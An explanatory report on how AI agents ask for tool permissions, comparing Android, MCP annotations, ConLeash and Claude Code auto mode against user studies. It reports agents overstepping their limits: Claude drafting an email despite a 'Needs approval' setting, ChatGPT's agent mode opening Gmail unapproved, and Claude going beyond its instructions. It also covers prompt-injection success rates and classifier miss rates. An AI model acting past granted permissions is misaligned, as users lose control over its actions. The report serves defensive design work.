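A server's developer writes the annotations for its tools, and nothing in the protocol forces the tools to behave as annotated. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations* therefore says that software should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. On Android, an app can request the READ_CONTACTS permission but cannot change the protection level that Google has assigned to that permission.

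Annotations are therefore most useful for servers that the user already trusts. For other servers, the agent's software needs a separate way to enforce restrictions. A container like AgentBound's could prevent a server annotated as read-only from changing local files, but it could not stop the server from deleting records through an online service that the user had approved.

A Model Context Protocol working group is considering whether the four current annotations are adequate, along with six proposals for new or different ones. It is also considering annotations on a tool's results, which could describe the data a particular call returned.

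### Which designs are common

The designs differ in what they classify and in how much one approval covers:

| Design | What it lists | Levels of risk | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Permissions | Protection levels | A permission group, until the user revokes it |
| AgentBound | 18 capabilities | None | Particular folders, addresses or variables |
| SemaClaw | Individual tools | Two tiers | One call to an external tool |
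| Noyan's scheme | 15 permissions | Three tiers | No user approval; the system grants permissions for one task |
| MCP annotations | Individual tools | Four hints | Left to the agent's software |

To find out how agents let users set their own rules, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They counted the ways in which a user could state a rule:

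| What the user does | Research systems (of 21) | Commercial agents (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes rules in ordinary language | 6 | 0 |
| Chooses from fixed options, such as always, once or never | 5 | 4 |
| Nothing; the system offers no way to state a rule | 5 | 1 |
| Labels data as private or public | 3 | 0 |
| Writes rules in a set format | 2 | 0 |
| Writes a program | 1 | 0 |

The research column adds up to 22 because one system offers two methods. Phone-style menus are common in products but appear in fewer than a quarter of the research systems. Michael and Roesner found the systems by following citations from prominent papers, so the counts cover a selection of recent work and don't give exact shares for the whole field.

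Commercial agents and research systems also differ in who or what checks their actions. Four of the five commercial agents asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes, compared with three of the 21 research systems. Twelve research systems checked actions with ordinary program code. Several others used a language model, which is less predictable and can itself be misled by prompt injection.

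The commercial menus did not always work as their labels suggested. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though that tool was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but users who wanted to be sure that Claude would not use a tool without asking could only block it.

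OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had an explicit switch that let a language model review actions in the user's place. It was off by default and, once on, applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let the model approve file reads while still personally approving any sending of data. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action its permissions covered and offered no way to approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without the approval the chat mode required.

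Revoking a permission was also harder than on Android. Only six of the research systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a new session started without the old permissions. But a session that had received access to a folder kept it, even if the user returned later, and the researchers found no setting in the app to revoke it.

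## How coarse or fine the classification of agent tools should be

A finer scheme for agent tools asks the user more often, while a coarser one lets serious actions through on the strength of an answer about something milder. A constructed example makes it possible to count both effects. A user asks an agent to deal with a week's mail, and the agent makes 62 tool calls in this order:

- 20 searches
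- 30 messages read
- 5 drafts written
- 4 messages sent, 2 messages deleted and 1 forwarding rule created, which will copy future mail to another address

The last seven calls can do the most harm. The table shows how many prompts the user answers under each of five schemes, and how many of those seven calls are allowed by the user's approval of a milder tool (one for searching, reading or drafting). "Free" tools run without a prompt. The user approves every prompt, and in the first three schemes each approval lasts for the whole task.

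| Scheme | Prompts | Serious calls resting on approval of a milder tool |
|---|---|---|
| One group for the whole account | 1 | 7 |
| Free reading; one group for all writing tools | 1 | 7 |
| Free reading; one approval for each writing tool | 4 | 0 |
| Free reading and drafting; a prompt at each of the last seven calls | 7 | 0 |
| A prompt at every call | 62 | 0 |

In the second scheme, the prompt appears at the first draft, and "allow" also covers sending, deleting and forwarding. In the third, the user answers once each for drafting, sending, deleting and forwarding. Four of the seven serious calls, three sends and a deletion, are repeats that the agent makes without asking, so the zero in that row doesn't mean that the user saw all seven. Someone who approved a message to a colleague may never see a later message to a stranger.

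### More levels or narrower approvals

The second scheme has one more level than the first because it separates tools the agent can use without approval from those that need it. The extra level changes neither count, but it still has some value because the agent now asks for approval when it starts to write, and doesn't have to ask if it only reads.

The third scheme has the same two levels as the second and changes only what an approval covers, from all writing tools to one. This reduces the second count from seven to zero but adds three prompts. In the fourth scheme, each approval covers a single call, and drafting no longer needs approval. If drafting still needed approval, the fourth scheme would require 12 prompts instead of seven.

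A new level can help if it also removes a tool from its group. Suppose the second scheme moved forwarding rules to a settings page, much as Android did with background location. The user would then answer one prompt and make one visit to the settings, and the approval for drafting would cover six serious calls. Readers can therefore tell little about a scheme's safety from the number of levels unless the designer also specifies what an approval at each level covers.

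### When a server adds a tool later

Suppose the mail server at first offers tools only for searching, reading and drafting. The user approves the writing group when the agent first drafts a message, and the server's developer later adds a tool for setting forwarding rules to that group. Under Android's rule before version 8, the agent's next request for any writing tool would also give it the new one. Under the Android 8 rule, the agent would have to request the forwarding tool specifically, but would still get it without a prompt to the user.

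That difference gives apps some protection, but an agent requests a tool by calling it. One sentence in an email might cause the model to call it, so the Android 8 rule gives almost no protection here. A stricter rule would limit the user's approval to the tools that the server listed at the time and require a new prompt for any tool added later. In this example, the user would see one more prompt.

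The problem could arise with MCP because agents fetch a server's list of tools while they run. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks that the tools' names and descriptions are complete. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a server-wide "Always Allow" that silently approves every later call to that server. This would presumably cover tools added later, while an approval for one named tool would not.

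### The same tool with different inputs

READ_CALENDAR always protects the same kind of data, but the effect of a tool call depends heavily on its inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent has lasting approval to use a file search tool. The agent first searches the sales folder for prices, as the user expected, and later searches the user's whole home directory. The software allows both calls because it checks only the tool's name.

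Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does to it. The user's approval sets a boundary, such as reading files in one folder. ConLeash lets later calls inside the boundary run without a prompt and asks the user again about calls outside it. A language model translates each call into the four properties, but ordinary program logic makes the decision.

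In the mail example, suppose three of the four messages go to colleagues and one goes to an outside address. The user approves sending to anyone at the company. The user then sees five prompts, one more than under the third scheme in the table. The extra prompt appears before the message to the outside address is sent.

The researchers tested the idea on 50 work sessions from six developers and judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%). Server-wide and tool-wide approvals caught none, by definition, because a blanket approval has no boundary for a call to cross. The researchers also labelled the crossings by their own definition and did not count how many would have done harm. Their result does show that inputs drift outside the original approval in about one call in five.

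Narrower coverage does not necessarily produce more prompts. In a trial with 16 people, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered a whole tool. Existing boundaries covered 41.9% of the calls under ConLeash, so those calls needed no prompt. However, the trial was small, and the language model took 4.69 seconds to describe each call, which would noticeably delay a mail agent that makes 62 calls.

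### Tools that can do almost anything

No single risk level fits a shell tool, because it runs whatever command the agent writes. One call may list the files in a folder and the next may erase them. Reading the command doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

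Lasting approval for a shell tool allows nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent.

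Claude Code's auto mode puts the level on the call instead of the tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run freely.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run freely, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps a record of changes.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, which allows or blocks each call.

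The classifier judges what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. Auto mode also ignores the user's broad rules for interpreters, since those rules would let commands skip this check.

A classifier handles shell commands much better than a fixed label could, but it may misjudge the risk level. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, "Clean up the PR" asks for work on a proposed code change but does not mention overwriting the project's history. Like a permission group, the classifier therefore has to determine how far an earlier approval extends.

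### Text that changes what the agent does

Prompt injection makes it important when the user approves an action. By the time the mail agent sends anything, it has read 30 messages from other people, any of which could contain an attacker's instructions. If the user approves sending at the start of the task, they do so before the agent has read any of these messages. Asking for approval just before sending at least shows the user what the agent is about to do.

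How easily text can steer an agent depends a good deal on the model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, and that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 5.83% with automated review and 19.03% with full access. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so attacks optimised against a newer one might succeed more often. But the figures suggest that permissions are a backup to the model's own resistance to these attacks, and matter most when the model is easier to mislead.

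### Who sets the label, and whether the action can be undone

The developer of an MCP server labels its tools, but a language model could label them instead. Yan tried this on 100 unfamiliar tools, using their names, descriptions and input formats. The model's main label matched the human reviewers' label for 90% of the tools, but its complete set of labels matched for only 69%. In a simulation on the full set of 120 tools, rules meant to block a whole type of action missed 14% of the tools of that type. The tests didn't include deliberately misleading descriptions, which would probably have made the results worse.

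For agents, the most useful label may be whether an action can be undone, which Android's levels do not indicate. Deleting a message is minor if it stays in the bin for a month, but serious if it disappears at once. A user can remove a forwarding rule but cannot retrieve the mail it has already copied. A tool's designer can sometimes lower the risk by making an action reversible, whereas changing the action's label leaves the risk the same.

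Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission prompts make it clearer whether an action can be undone. One software developer they interviewed relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. Yan suggests replacing some prompts with a short countdown. A reversible action would go ahead unless the user cancelled it, and the user could still undo it afterwards.

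### Approval rates and fatigue

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people who worked in software and used agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

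People may overestimate how careful they are. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. These rates alone don't prove that anyone clicked without reading, because most requests are probably for harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve.

A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also gathering evidence for a feature it was about to make the default.

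Testers refused a dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. The difference looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If the pattern held for mail, a prompt at every call would make the forwarding rule the 62nd prompt, by which point almost everyone would approve it. Asking only about the last seven calls would make it the seventh, although even a 17% refusal rate is poor protection.

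Fatigue also leads people to switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because users preferred that risk to answering hundreds of prompts a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a related pattern among people reviewing code written by agents, who approved more over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper acknowledges that some of this may have been justified trust, but the drop in effort seemed too large for trust alone to explain.

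People do notice some distinctions, however. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These figures reflect self-reported habits rather than observed decisions, but they support at least a separate level for read-only access.

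### Predicting what the user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that neither of Android's main ways of asking for permission suits agents. Approval at installation works only if someone can list the necessary data beforehand, but an agent works out what it needs as it goes. Approval at run time suits apps that need a few resources. An agent may need many pieces of personal data for one request, and constantly asking the user would defeat the purpose of automation.

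The first objection seems right for most tasks, though Wu and colleagues accept that approval in advance could still work for connecting an agent to an account. The second objection depends on how much each answer covers. Asking at all 62 calls would make the mail agent nearly useless, but asking once for each writing tool takes only four prompts. The difficulty is keeping the number of prompts that low without letting one answer cover too much.

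The researchers instead propose an assistant that learns from a user's past decisions and answers on their behalf. They asked 205 people how an imaginary agent should handle personal data in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. Participants could always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. The assistant combined a language model that was given some of a person's earlier answers with a system that searched for people with similar preferences.

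It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. When it made only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and would leave the rest to the user.

The test also left out the hardest decisions, those in which people wanted to be asked again. It used only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of the total. Of these, 69.3% were approvals, so an assistant that approved every request would have had that score. The model scored 66.9% for people whose past decisions it had not seen, although it did refuse some requests. With all the available history, it still approved 15.2% of the requests that people had wanted to refuse.

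Using people's answers as the target has a deeper problem, because a model that predicts those answers perfectly will also reproduce the mistakes in them. When participants wrongly believed that the agent needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. The study covered only access to data, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict approval for sending, deleting or forwarding.

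### Rules that users write in advance

Users could instead set a few rules themselves and let the software apply them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering mail and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task.

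One group of participants approved or refused every action. A second group received prompts only for the ten actions a language model had flagged, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
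|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who used their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

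Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the agent should never take an action but had then set the rule to "ask". Participants approved 24 of these actions when the prompt appeared.

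It is unclear why these participants approved more. They saw prompts only for types of action they had marked "ask", so the comparison excluded people who chose "never". That can explain only part of the difference, because 31 of the 35 still saw a prompt for the lounge pass, and 61% of them approved, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action. Yan also recruited extra people for this condition after the initial random assignment, although the initial sample alone gave a similar result.

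Some of the overreach was harmless. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of people approved it even when they were deciding on every action. The whole day was also simulated, so nobody could lose money or data by approving an action.

The coarse categories explain some of the preference for "ask". Spending, sending and deleting each included actions that the task required, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have permitted overreach. But 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, a category that contained only overreach, though they couldn't have known that in advance. Yan suggests letting people turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

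### The best case for coarse schemes

If people catch only about one dangerous command in seven, most extra prompts add work without adding much safety. A coarse scheme can save the user's attention for the few decisions where it is likely to help, and can show more information at each one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

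*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes approving a plan instead of each step as one remedy for fatigue. The mail agent could finish its 50 searches and reads, then show the user one list of the four messages and their recipients, the two deletions and the forwarding rule. The user would see only one prompt, and approval of a milder tool would not cover any of the serious calls. This works only if the software holds the agent to the list, and users might not read a long list, as happened with the permission lists Android showed at installation.

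Broad approvals are also safer when something else limits the damage. If the agent works on a copy of the files with no network access, there is little reason to ask about each change. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Isolation helps less with mail, where the purpose is to reach other people.

### The best case for fine schemes

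A narrow limit can protect someone who doesn't read prompts. If the mail agent may write only to company addresses, an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it send a message to an outsider unless the user agrees to widen the limit. A broad approval leaves that user with no protection. Since people often miss dangerous commands, there is as much reason to make approvals narrower as to show fewer prompts.

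Fine limits are weak if reaching one only triggers another prompt, because the user may approve that by reflex too, as Yan's participants often did. They are most useful when some of them end in a refusal. In ConLeash, users can write prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as never sending a tax form to other people. Li and colleagues had their 16 participants write 48 of these, and the software enforced 45. The other three were too vague for it to interpret. People can evidently state firm limits when asked, even though few of Yan's participants chose "never" from a menu.

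Fine-grained classifications are hard to build well. They need rules that take little effort to write, have a precise meaning and do not depend on a language model for enforcement. None of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed fully achieved all three.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about how often to ask and the second about how much an answer should cover. The mail agent could have only three levels. Searching, reading, drafting and moving messages to a recoverable bin would need no approval. Sending would need an approval that covers a range of addresses, and a forwarding rule would need approval every time. With three messages to colleagues and one to an outsider, the user would answer three prompts, one fewer than in the third scheme in the table, and no serious call would be allowed because the user had approved a milder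 tool. The two deletions would run without a prompt, but the user could reverse them. It is still unknown whether people would read those three prompts more carefully than testers read theirs.
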